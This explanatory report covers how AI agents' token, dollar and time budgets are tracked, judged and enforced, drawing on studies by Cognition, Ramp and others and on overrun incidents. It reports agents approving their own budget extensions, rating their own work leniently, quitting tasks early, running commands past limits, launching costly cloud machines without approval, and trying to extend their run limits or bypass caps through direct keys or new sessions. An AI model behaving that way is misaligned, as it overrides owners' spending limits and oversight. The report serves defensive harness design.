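According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive the size of their context window at the start of a conversation. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, which is 200,000 tokens for these two. After each tool call, the platform adds an update, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining.

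This count helps an agent avoid running out of room, but it does not measure cost, since it leaves out re-reading.

No other Claude model receives these automatic updates. For some later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, developers can instead set a task budget, the token countdown described at the start. Anthropic says Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and finish gracefully, but its documentation gives no measurements of how well this works.

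### When a wrong count ends the work early

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, running in the company's coding agent Devin, summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. This is useful when space is short, but the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete with plenty of room remaining, which Cognition calls "context anxiety".

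The hurry could also waste tokens, because the model wrote more notes when it had less space and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. The notes could leave out important details of the task, so they were not a safe substitute for Devin's own record.

Cognition first tried instructions telling the model not to wrap up early, and found that it had to repeat them at the beginning and end of the prompt. It then enabled a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, which worked well. If the model's count followed the larger window, it would still have shown 800,000 tokens remaining at the cap. The model worked normally because, by its own estimate, it had plenty of space. The disadvantage is that nothing prompts such a model to save its work before the real limit, so the harness has to do that.

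Cognition doesn't report how often the model stopped early or explain why its estimates were wrong even though the platform supplied a count. Its account is still useful evidence that an agent's estimate of its remaining space can affect its work, particularly since the behaviour changed when the context window appeared to be a different size. An agent trained to respond to its budget may respond correctly to its estimate and still stop at the wrong time because the estimate is wrong.

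Later Claude models don't receive the automatic count, and Anthropic has deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform. That removes one possible source of the problem, but doesn't show that later models judge their remaining space correctly. They can still stop early when a task budget is too small or when a developer's mistake makes the countdown fall too fast. Anthropic warns that this happens if the developer's software re-sends the full conversation and also subtracts past use from the budget.

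To avoid this, the developer should set the budget once and let the platform track usage. But if the software replaces earlier steps with a summary, the platform loses its record of past usage, and the developer has to tell it how much of the budget is left. Anthropic also recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, and starting with a budget that covers 99% of them.

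## Should the agent itself decide whether to spend more?

When an agent reaches its budget with the task unfinished, someone or something has to decide whether more work is worth paying for. The agent has seen all the work so far, but it has been told to finish the task, usually without being told what a token is worth. Ramp concludes from its 2026 experiments that a separate system should decide. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it published the study as an article on its own website, not as a peer-reviewed paper. The experiments give good reason to doubt an agent's decision to extend its own budget, but much less reason to trust the separate controller Ramp used instead.

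### An agent that approves its own budget

Ramp gave GPT-5.4 an initial budget of 50,000 tokens for each SWE-bench Verified problem, with a live counter and a warning that the task would fail if the budget ran out. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the other models ever mentioned the counter. Ramp says that success rates, spending and turn counts barely changed, though it gives no figures. It says they still didn't change when it told the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agent never called it in over 5,000 turns.

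Agents do sometimes ask for help when they have a tool for it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they couldn't complete without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. Adding a tool for escalating to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, although one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. These agents had instructions on when to escalate, whereas Ramp doesn't report what its agent was told about the request tool.

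Ramp next paused the agent at the token limit and made it decide whether to approve its own extension. When approval was the default, the agent approved 97% of the time. Changing only the wording, so that the prompt presented approval and denial neutrally, lowered the rate to 79%.

Ramp doesn't report how many of the extended runs succeeded, so neither figure shows that the approvals were mistakes. Denying an extension left the task incomplete, and the agent faced no penalty for using extra tokens, so an agent told to fix a bug had good reason to continue. Ramp acknowledges this and describes denial as self-sabotage for an agent with such instructions.

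### A separate controller

In the last set of experiments, the agent stopped at the limit and a second model, the controller, decided whether to extend the run. The controller received the task and a snapshot of the work (tokens used, files modified, tests run and commands executed), but not the agent's assessment of its own progress.

Ramp gave the controller a scoring rule. Approval earned 1 point if the run later succeeded and 0 if it failed, while denial earned half a point either way. The expected score for approval equals the chance of success, so the controller should approve when that chance exceeds one half.

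The threshold of one half comes from Ramp's choice of scores. If a successful result is worth V and continuing costs C, the general rule is

approve if p × V > C, which is the same as p > C / V

For a result worth $20 and an extension costing $4, the threshold is a 20% chance of success ($4 / $20). At a 30% chance, the extension has an expected value of $6 and is worth buying, but at 10% its expected value is $2, which is less than it costs. Money already spent doesn't count, because neither decision recovers it.

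C has to include the full cost of finishing the job. Ramp's approval let the run continue to the end, so one decision covered that cost. If a platform sells extensions one at a time, a poor estimate can be expensive. Suppose each $4 extension has a 10% chance of finishing the job, but the controller estimates 25% every time. It will keep approving extensions, and the owner will pay an average of $40 for a $20 result unless a hard cutoff limits the total.

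The rule also changes if the agent can submit the work it already has. Suppose its current patch has a 65% chance of being correct and more work would raise that to 70%. On a $20 result, those five percentage points are worth $1, so a $4 extension isn't worth buying, even though 70% is far above the 20% threshold.

### How well did the controllers judge?

Ramp tested six controllers on 100 runs that had reached the limit. Half would succeed with more budget and half would fail, so a controller that always approved or always denied would be right 50% of the time.

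| Controller | Correct, from workspace evidence | Share approved | Correct, told that about half succeed | Correct, given each task's probability | Correct, bad advice | Correct, good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 56% | 52% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 59% | 56% | 100% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 55% | 58% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 56% | 60% | 100% | 18% | 98% |
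| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 53% | 62% | 100% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 55% | 61% | 100% | 34% | 90% |

Only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly did better than chance when they had only workspace evidence. GPT-5.4 denied more extensions as a controller than as the working agent, but its decisions were no better than chance.

The approval shares above, all between 53% and 59%, come from Ramp's own table. GPT-5.4, for example, approved 58% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail, which is 59% overall. This doesn't match the text, where Ramp writes that four of the six models approved "in almost every case". The difference matters for improving a controller, because one that approves nearly everything might only need a stricter threshold, while one that approves good and bad runs equally often can't tell them apart.

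When Ramp gave the controllers each task's own probability of success, all six made every decision correctly, so they could evidently compare a probability with one half and act on the result. But the probability must have been on the correct side of one half in all 100 cases, which means it effectively revealed the answer. Owners don't have such a figure while a run is in progress.

Five of the six controllers also followed advice from an unnamed colleague, whether it was right or wrong. Deferring to a colleague can be sensible when one's own evidence is weak, but warning the controllers that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. In one run that later succeeded, Opus 4.6 approved because a patch existed and the scripts that reproduced the bug had run successfully, while Opus 4.7 thought the odds were even and followed advice to deny. This is a good reason to withhold the working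 agent's self-assessment from the controller, since a claim to be nearly finished would also act as advice.

Whether a controller that is right 67% of the time is worth using depends on the cost of an extension and the value of a success. If each success in Ramp's balanced cases is worth $20 and each extension costs $10, which corresponds to Ramp's threshold, approving every run breaks even, while Opus 4.7's decisions earn an average of $1.70 per case. If extensions cost $4, approving every run earns $6 per case and Opus 4.7's decisions earn only $5, because the model denies too many runs that would have succeeded. A controller told to use the lower threshold might approve more of them. Ramp says it repeated the test with different payoffs but doesn't publish the results.

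Ramp also didn't test how the working agent would judge the same 100 cases if given the scoring rule. The controller and the agent had different instructions, information and incentives, so the study can't show how much separating the two contributed to the result.

### Do models go easier on their own work?

Ramp attributes the agent's approvals partly to a bias that Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured in ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to rate an action, such as a code patch, either in a fresh conversation or straight after producing it. Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own earlier output.

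When models rated their own patches for SWE-bench problems in the conversation where they wrote them, the ratings were more generous and less accurate. In a fresh conversation, the model rated a patch that passed the tests above a patch that failed them in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The model was most lenient toward incorrect patches. Telling it "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation made little difference, so the bias comes mainly from where the work appears in the conversation. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

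This supports moving the judgement to a new context, even if the same model makes it. But Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that had worked for many turns, and their models rated finished work. Ramp's controllers had to predict how unfinished work would turn out, which probably explains why they did much worse than one might expect from the 99%.

Leniency might also make an agent spend too little, because an agent that overrates its patch might stop too soon. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found the opposite problem. When the project's tests first passed, they asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it wanted to submit its patch. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and usually ignored the question and issued its next command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests used for scoring.

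The same model also made the submission decision in a fresh context, where it saw only the problem, the patch and the passing test. This judge stopped 37% of runs and saved 14.0% of the cost, whereas acting on the agent's own answers had changed the cost by less than 1%. Separating the judge from the run therefore helped, but it still marked 160 of the 272 already correct patches as needing more work. A simple rule, stopping once the tests had passed twice on an unchanged patch, saved 20.8% of the cost with the same half-point fall in the share of problems solved.

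### Stated confidence and actual decisions

A model might estimate its chances reasonably well and still make a decision that doesn't fit the estimate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with questions that models could answer or skip. A correct answer earned 1 point, a skipped question earned 0 and a wrong answer lost L points. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × L, so a model should answer only if

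c ≥ L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and if it loses 100 points, at least 99%. But the models answered nearly everything at penalties from 0.1 to 100. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or more. Its decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

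The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. This raised all ten models' scores on HLE, but every score stayed below zero, which is the score for skipping every question. The stated confidence was too high by roughly 47 to 85 percentage points on average, so even with a correct formula, too many wrong answers were counted.

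These were single questions with no tools or budget, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent deciding whether to continue. A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to the internal confidence that influences its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that strengthening or suppressing models' internal confidence signals changed how often they withheld an answer.

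### Could the agent decide if it knew the odds?

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) make the best case for letting the agent decide. They argue that models can weigh costs against uncertainty if they have usable probabilities. In their simplest test, one of three boxes held a prize. The model could guess a box or check one first, but every check reduced the value of the prize. If a check leaves 70% of the value and one box has an 80% chance of holding the prize, the model should guess that box without checking.

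Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, followed the best possible strategy in 94% of games when it knew the probabilities and could reason first, which shows that even a small model can weigh its options. It did so in 20% of games when it knew the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and in 23% when it didn't know them. The 23% isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because the best strategy depends on the probabilities.

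The gains were modest in more realistic tasks. In one, the model could answer a trivia question directly or look it up and take a penalty. Supplying probabilities raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, where 1 would mean answering every question correctly with no penalty. In another, an agent had to read a data file in an unknown format, and could test its assumptions about the format before running its code. Agents trained by reinforcement learning earned 0.259 without the probabilities and 0.268 with them. The agent trained without them always ran a test first, however large the penalty for testing was compared with that for simply trying the code, while the agent trained with them took the relative penalties into account.

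The agent made the decisions in these experiments, but it had help estimating the probabilities. For the trivia questions, Ding and colleagues started with the model's stated confidence and corrected it using its record on other questions, which cut the average error from about 62 percentage points to 3. For the files, they trained a small separate model to predict the format from the filename. They didn't test an agent that had worked on a task for many turns and then had to decide whether to extend its own budget, so their results don't rule out the self-approval that Ramp observed.

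An agent can also learn when to stop without calculating any odds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the rule of submitting after two passes. Over six training runs, the fine-tuned model cut costs by 30% on average and its solve rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the results don't rule out a larger loss of quality.

### What a separate controller fixes and what it leaves

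A separate controller has no instructions to finish the task and judges the work outside the conversation that produced it, so it lacks the agent's bias toward continuing. It also lets the owner state the value of the result and the cost of continuing in the same neutral terms every time, so that the decision isn't determined by whichever option is the default. Both benefits remain even if the controller runs on the same model as the agent, but neither gives the controller a better estimate of the chance of success.

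An estimate can be imperfect and still save money, as the tokens saved by acting on BAGEN's "impossible" answers suggest, but the saving also has to pay for the monitoring. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a break-even condition. Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if

share of spending saved > monitoring cost as a share of spending + share of successful runs stopped

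In one experiment, leading models read the latest three steps of a coding run, every three steps, and predicted whether it would fail. Between a failing run and a successful one with similar spending, they gave the failing run the higher risk score in about 60% to 75% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did best, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stopping the runs it flagged saved 16% of the spending and lost about 4% of the successes, but the monitoring cost 45% of the original spending, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. A controller that decides only once, at the budget limit, would cost far less.

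Liang and colleagues also trained small models on the outcomes of past runs to act as monitors. They tested their main monitor on 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $28.44 in total. The monitor cost 44 cents, while using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge cost $33.20. The monitor let 99% of the successful runs finish and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a costlier set of problems, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. An owner who needs those results might reasonably prefer to pay more.

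An agent's early work may reveal little about how a particular attempt will end. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same problem. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could partly distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same problem. A controller that can only judge difficulty could have refused the hard problems before the agent spent anything. In 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold they tried, letting attempts continue solved more problems at a lower average cost than stopping weak-looking ones and starting again. They used simple statistical models and one small language model, so a stronger controller might detect more, especially later in the run.

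A controller can improve its estimate by gathering evidence before it decides. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) describes a controller that estimates the probability that the current code is correct and updates it after each check. It weighs the cost of another check against verifying the code, generating a new version or stopping.

The same method could apply to the $4 extension. Suppose the chance of success is 15%, just below the 20% threshold, and a cheap test passes in 80% of runs that will succeed and 40% of runs that will fail. If the test passes, the chance of success rises to (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4), or about 26%, and the controller should approve the extension. If the test fails, the chance drops to about 6% and the controller should deny it. The owner needs records of enough finished runs to know both pass rates.

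## How can a limit be enforced from outside the agent?

A controller can decide whether an agent may spend more, but some software has to stop the agent when the controller refuses. The harness usually does this, because the agent's model calls pass through it. It can refuse a call even if the agent hasn't seen its budget or has misjudged it. A cap can also stop runs that would have succeeded (in one experiment described earlier, it lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 points), and a badly built cap can fail to limit spending.

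### Checking before each call

To enforce a cap, the harness keeps a ledger, which is the authoritative record of what the run has used. The safest method checks the ledger before every call:

1. At the start, the harness sets aside a final allowance for saving the work and records it as reserved.
2. Before each call, it works out the most that the call could cost.
3. It allows the call only if spent + reserved + worst-case next charge ≤ cap.
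4. If the call passes, the harness adds the worst-case charge to the reserved total and then sends the call.
5. When the provider returns the usage record, the harness settles the call. It removes the reservation and adds the actual charge to the amount spent.
6. When no ordinary call fits any more, the harness releases the final allowance, and the agent uses it to save or submit what it has.

The harness can calculate the most a call could cost because it has the full input and can limit the length of the reply. Suppose the cap is $5.00 and the run has spent $3.00. Another 30 cents is reserved for a call in progress, and 75 cents is held for the final allowance. The next call will send 40,000 tokens at $10 per million and may return up to 4,000 at $50 per million. If the provider writes the whole context to its cache at a 25% surcharge, the input costs 50 cents, and the longest possible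 reply costs 20 cents. The total is $3.00 + $0.30 + $0.75 + $0.70 = $4.75, so the harness allows the call. If most of the context was already cached and the reply is short, the call may cost only 12 cents, and the harness releases the other 58 cents.

The final allowance must cover the cost of reading the whole context again. In this example, a last call to save the work could cost 70 cents, so the harness should raise the allowance as the context grows. The harness can also copy the agent's files at regular intervals without a model call.

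Nobody can tell how many tokens a call will use until it returns, so Ye and Tan conclude that their own system can't stop one expensive call from exceeding the budget. Setting a maximum reply length solves most of this problem, because the reply is the part the harness can't count in advance. Weinberger and Hozez found that usage records don't always reproduce the bill exactly, so a cap in dollars still needs a margin.

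### Why checking afterwards is too late

A simpler harness adds up usage after each call and stops the run once the total reaches the cap. If calls run one at a time, the run exceeds the cap by at most the last call's usage.

The overshoot can be much larger when calls run in parallel. Suppose the cap is 1,000,000 tokens and the run has used 999,999 when the harness starts eight calls, each of which may use up to 50,000. Every call passes the check, because the total is still below the cap. Together they can use 400,000 tokens and take the total to 1,399,999.

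Reservations prevent this. If the run has used 900,000 tokens, the first two calls reserve the remaining 100,000 and the other six have to wait. If those two calls use only 10,000 each, 80,000 tokens are free and one more call can start. But the check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two calls could read the ledger before either had written to it, and both could reserve the same tokens.

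However, reservations tie up budget that most calls never use. If a typical call uses 5,000 tokens, eight reservations of 50,000 hold back 400,000 tokens for work that needs about 40,000. A developer can reduce the waste by lowering the maximum reply length, but this may cut some replies short.

### Budgets that several agents share

Parallel agents can overspend together even if each one checks its own spending carefully. In an example from *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), two agents share an unspent budget of 10. Either can validly spend 6, but if both do, they spend 12. Neither agent made a mistake, since neither could see what the other was about to spend.

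Heng, who works at the company Tote AI, describes two ways to keep agents within a shared budget. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each requests 6, with a central ledger the first request goes through and the second fails, because only 4 remain. With fixed quotas, each agent gets its own share in advance, such as 5. The agents then don't have to check a common record, but neither can spend 6, even if the other needs nothing.

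Heng compared the two on a task from TeamBench, a set of tests for teams of agents. A planner wrote the plan, an executor ran commands and a verifier checked the result. The team could run 20 commands in total.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Live count shown, no enforcement | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Central ledger refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
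| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The live count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, but most teams still exceeded the limit. The ledger blocked between 1 and 32 further attempts per run, so the agents had not planned to stop at 20. Average progress on the task did not fall in the ledger runs. The quota runs scored higher still, but Heng had removed an extra check that applied to the ledger runs, so the scores don't show that quotas work better.

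These results come from one model and five runs per arrangement. If the ledger and the live count had the same effect, a gap as large as 4 against 0 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The harness refuses the 21st command, so it is unsurprising that no team ran more than 20. It is more informative that the teams kept trying to run commands when they could see that none were left.

The ledger has to count whatever the owner wants to limit. In an earlier round of the same experiment, Heng's first guard made no difference because it counted entries in a record internal to the task, while the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands against the limit of 20. An owner could make the same mistake by capping new tokens when most of the bill comes from re-reading context.

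### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan propose a fuller system, in which every agent works under a contract with seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

In the contract, I defines the input the agent accepts, and O defines the output it must deliver, including a minimum quality. S lists the tools and skills it may use. R sets a separate budget for each resource, such as tokens, web searches and dollars, and T sets the start time and duration. Φ contains the success criteria, each with a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to a set threshold. Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. Using up any one budget ends it, even if the others are barely used.

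A contract starts as a draft and becomes active once the system has reserved the resources. It ends when the agent fulfils it, breaches a limit or runs out of time, or when someone cancels it. Recording how it ended makes it possible to tell a finished run from one that the monitor cut short.

An agent can delegate part of its work through smaller contracts, but their budgets may not add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan call this conservation. They recommend holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and returning whatever an agent doesn't use to a common pool:

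available = reserve + the sum of (allocated − used) over all finished agents

With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the parent might hold back 10,000 and give three agents 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 18,000, it returns 12,000, and the parent then has 22,000 to give the others. This avoids some of the waste of fixed quotas, but the parent can't reassign tokens held by an agent that is still working.

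Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Task | Without a contract | With a contract | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and review code (70 problems) | No token limit, up to 6 rounds | 50,000 tokens, up to 3 rounds | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| Research a topic (50 topics) | No limits | 100,000 tokens divided among three agents, with limits per tool | No conservation violations |
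| Solve logic puzzles (50 puzzles) | No such group | Limits of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, with more reasoning at each level | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Draft crisis messages (24 scenarios) | No limits or quality threshold | Quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens; no significant change in quality |

Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. This saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the budget information in the prompts, or both, and the experiment can't separate them. The token cap can't have caused it, because use varied so little between the runs with contracts that none can have exceeded about 30,000 tokens. (A single run at 50,000 would have made the variance three times the published figure.) A few very long runs seem to have raised the average for the group without contracts, so the saving on a typical problem was probably smaller. The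 agents with contracts solved five fewer problems, which could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

Having no conservation violations shows only that the software never allocated more than it had. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor checked only after each action. Conserving allocations therefore doesn't guarantee that agents stay within them, unless the harness also reserves the tokens each call will need.

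In the puzzle experiment, 26% of the runs with a 30-second limit timed out and 30% failed. If a timeout counted as a failure, the time limit accounts for 13 of the 15 failures, and the lack of extended reasoning explains very little. The best evidence for limiting rounds comes from the crisis experiment, where one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while its counterpart with a contract delivered a message.

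### Overruns in practice

Ye and Tan begin their paper with a widely repeated story in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team discovered this only when a $47,000 bill arrived. Ye and Tan's source is a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups. Anhaia (2026), in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to an earlier post on Medium. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published that post.

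*When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) calls the eleven-day loop "a real documented incident". It may well have happened, but the story traces back to one person's account, with no independent confirmation. The figure also appears in a different story, in tianpan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance*, where a single agent retries a failing data service 2.3 million times and runs up a bill of $47,312.40.

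Better evidence comes from a Financial Times report based on internal discussions at Amazon, which Jacobs relays in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*. Amazon used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. The project failed after spending $1.8 million, 860% over its budget, and nobody noticed the overrun for five months. The budget must have been about $190,000, so a cap at that amount would have stopped the project at roughly a tenth of its final cost. Two other projects overran by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples and did not reflect how its teams use AI. The three cases show that a project can overspend when its budget exists only as a plan, but they are not evidence that an agent disregarded a limit it had seen.

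An agent can also spend money too quickly for a person to react. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) cites a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial firm repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted record and made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. At that rate, more than $800 a minute, a ten-minute delay before a cap took effect would have cost over $8,000.

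### What platforms can cap

Docker, a company known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, lets an agent's owner cap its spending, tokens, working time or any combination of them. According to Docker's *Budget*, several agents can draw on one shared budget. If each agent had its own copy of the budget, a run could multiply its allowance by starting more agents.

Docker checks the limits between turns, so a run can overshoot by the turn in progress, and it advises owners to leave some headroom. A more serious gap is that the software counts the cost of a model with no listed price, such as one running on the owner's own server, as zero. It shows a warning, but a dollar cap can't stop the model. The owner can enter a price by hand or add a token cap. Stricter software would refuse a call that it couldn't price.

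A prepaid balance that refills automatically limits each payment but not total spending. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive whose prepaid account for AI tokens charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Budget alerts don't cap spending either, because somebody has to read them and act. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports on a small firm that normally spent $180 a month on Google's models and owed $82,314 after 48 hours. The charges came from a thief with a stolen access key rather than an agent, but an alert would not have stopped the spending in either case. The article adds that users of AI Studio, Google's service for developers, could set quotas on the number of requests, while Google Cloud users could set alerts at a dollar amount.

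Caps that depend on billing data can also act late. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the spend cap in AI Studio took four days to act instead of ten minutes. The sums were small and the complaint is unconfirmed. The harness can avoid relying on billing data by keeping its own ledger, based on the usage record that comes with each reply, and comparing it with the bill later.

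*Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent loop, each task and each day, with automatic cutoffs. It also recommends detecting unusual spending within minutes, rather than days later through billing data. Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* that Amazon sells tools to address runaway AI costs, a problem it has had itself.

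Platforms also differ in what happens to unfinished work. Docker ends the run with a message naming the limit and offers no option to continue. To raise the limit, the owner must edit a configuration file. Anthropic's platform for hosted agents only pauses the run, as in Avilla's example. AWS suggests slowing agents down or asking for approval before cutting them off, so that work continues at a reduced rate. Slowing an agent down gives people time to react but doesn't limit the total, so the agent still needs a cap.

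An agent may have finished its task by the time its budget stops it. Docker's software for evaluating agents records the stop separately from the result, and a run that reached its cap can still pass. If a harness instead logs every capped run as a failure, anyone using past runs to choose a budget can't tell whether the agent had finished the work or needed more money.

### Enforcing a time limit

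Time needs separate treatment because it passes even when the agent does nothing, and because it doesn't add up across parallel agents as tokens do. Eight agents working in parallel for a minute may use eight times as many tokens as one agent, but only one minute passes, so it makes no sense to divide an hour among them as if it were money.

A harness that checks the clock only between steps can't enforce a deadline. If an agent has 15 minutes and starts a 40-minute test suite in the 14th, the next check comes about 39 minutes late. Docker's time cap works this way, since it doesn't interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. It also adds up only the time that agents spend working, not the time the user spends reading or typing. The budget therefore doesn't run out while agents wait for the user, but a user who needs a result by three o'clock must set a separate timer.

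A timer that enforces a deadline has to run separately from the agent loop and be able to stop whatever is in progress. The harness can also give each tool call a time limit no longer than the time remaining, minus a few minutes for saving the work. If the harness cancels a model call, it should keep the budget for that call reserved until the provider reports the usage, because the provider may still charge for it.

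Stopping an agent's loop doesn't stop everything the agent has started. A background script may keep calling a model, and a rented machine keeps costing money until someone shuts it down. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that started five large cloud machines to scan a hobbyists' network, with no cost ceiling and no human approval. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894. A ledger that counts only model calls would have missed the cost of the machines. The article is a weak source, but any owner can check their own ledger for this gap.

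Even pressing stop may not end work that runs on the provider's servers. In *I Pressed Stop, Deep Research Pressed Continue*, another post on Google's forum, a user reports a charge of £187.74 for a research session they had stopped before leaving. Someone replied that the charge looked wrong and promised to investigate, so the cause is unconfirmed. The harness therefore needs a list of every process, sub-agent and machine the agent starts, so it can end them all and check that they have ended. Rented machines should also start with an expiry time, in case the harness fails.

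### Keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach

Some agents have tried to learn about or extend their own run limits. An agent with command-line access might also change a limit by accident, for example while tidying configuration files. The remedy in both cases is to give the agent read-only access to the ledger.

The harness can give the agent a read-only tool that returns the amounts spent, reserved and remaining. The ledger should run outside the agent's sandbox, as the timer in AgentTime did. The cap, the price list and the clock need the same protection, since changing any of them would change the result of the check. The agent can request a larger budget, but only the owner or the controller can approve the request.

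Even if the ledger is protected, an agent that holds the provider's access key can bypass it by writing a script that calls the model directly. The harness should therefore keep the key and make the calls on the agent's behalf. The same applies to cloud accounts and payment cards. An agent may also be able to get around a cap by opening new sessions. In Docker's system, each session starts with a fresh budget, so an agent that could do this could keep spending indefinitely. A daily cap across all sessions would limit how much it could spend each day.
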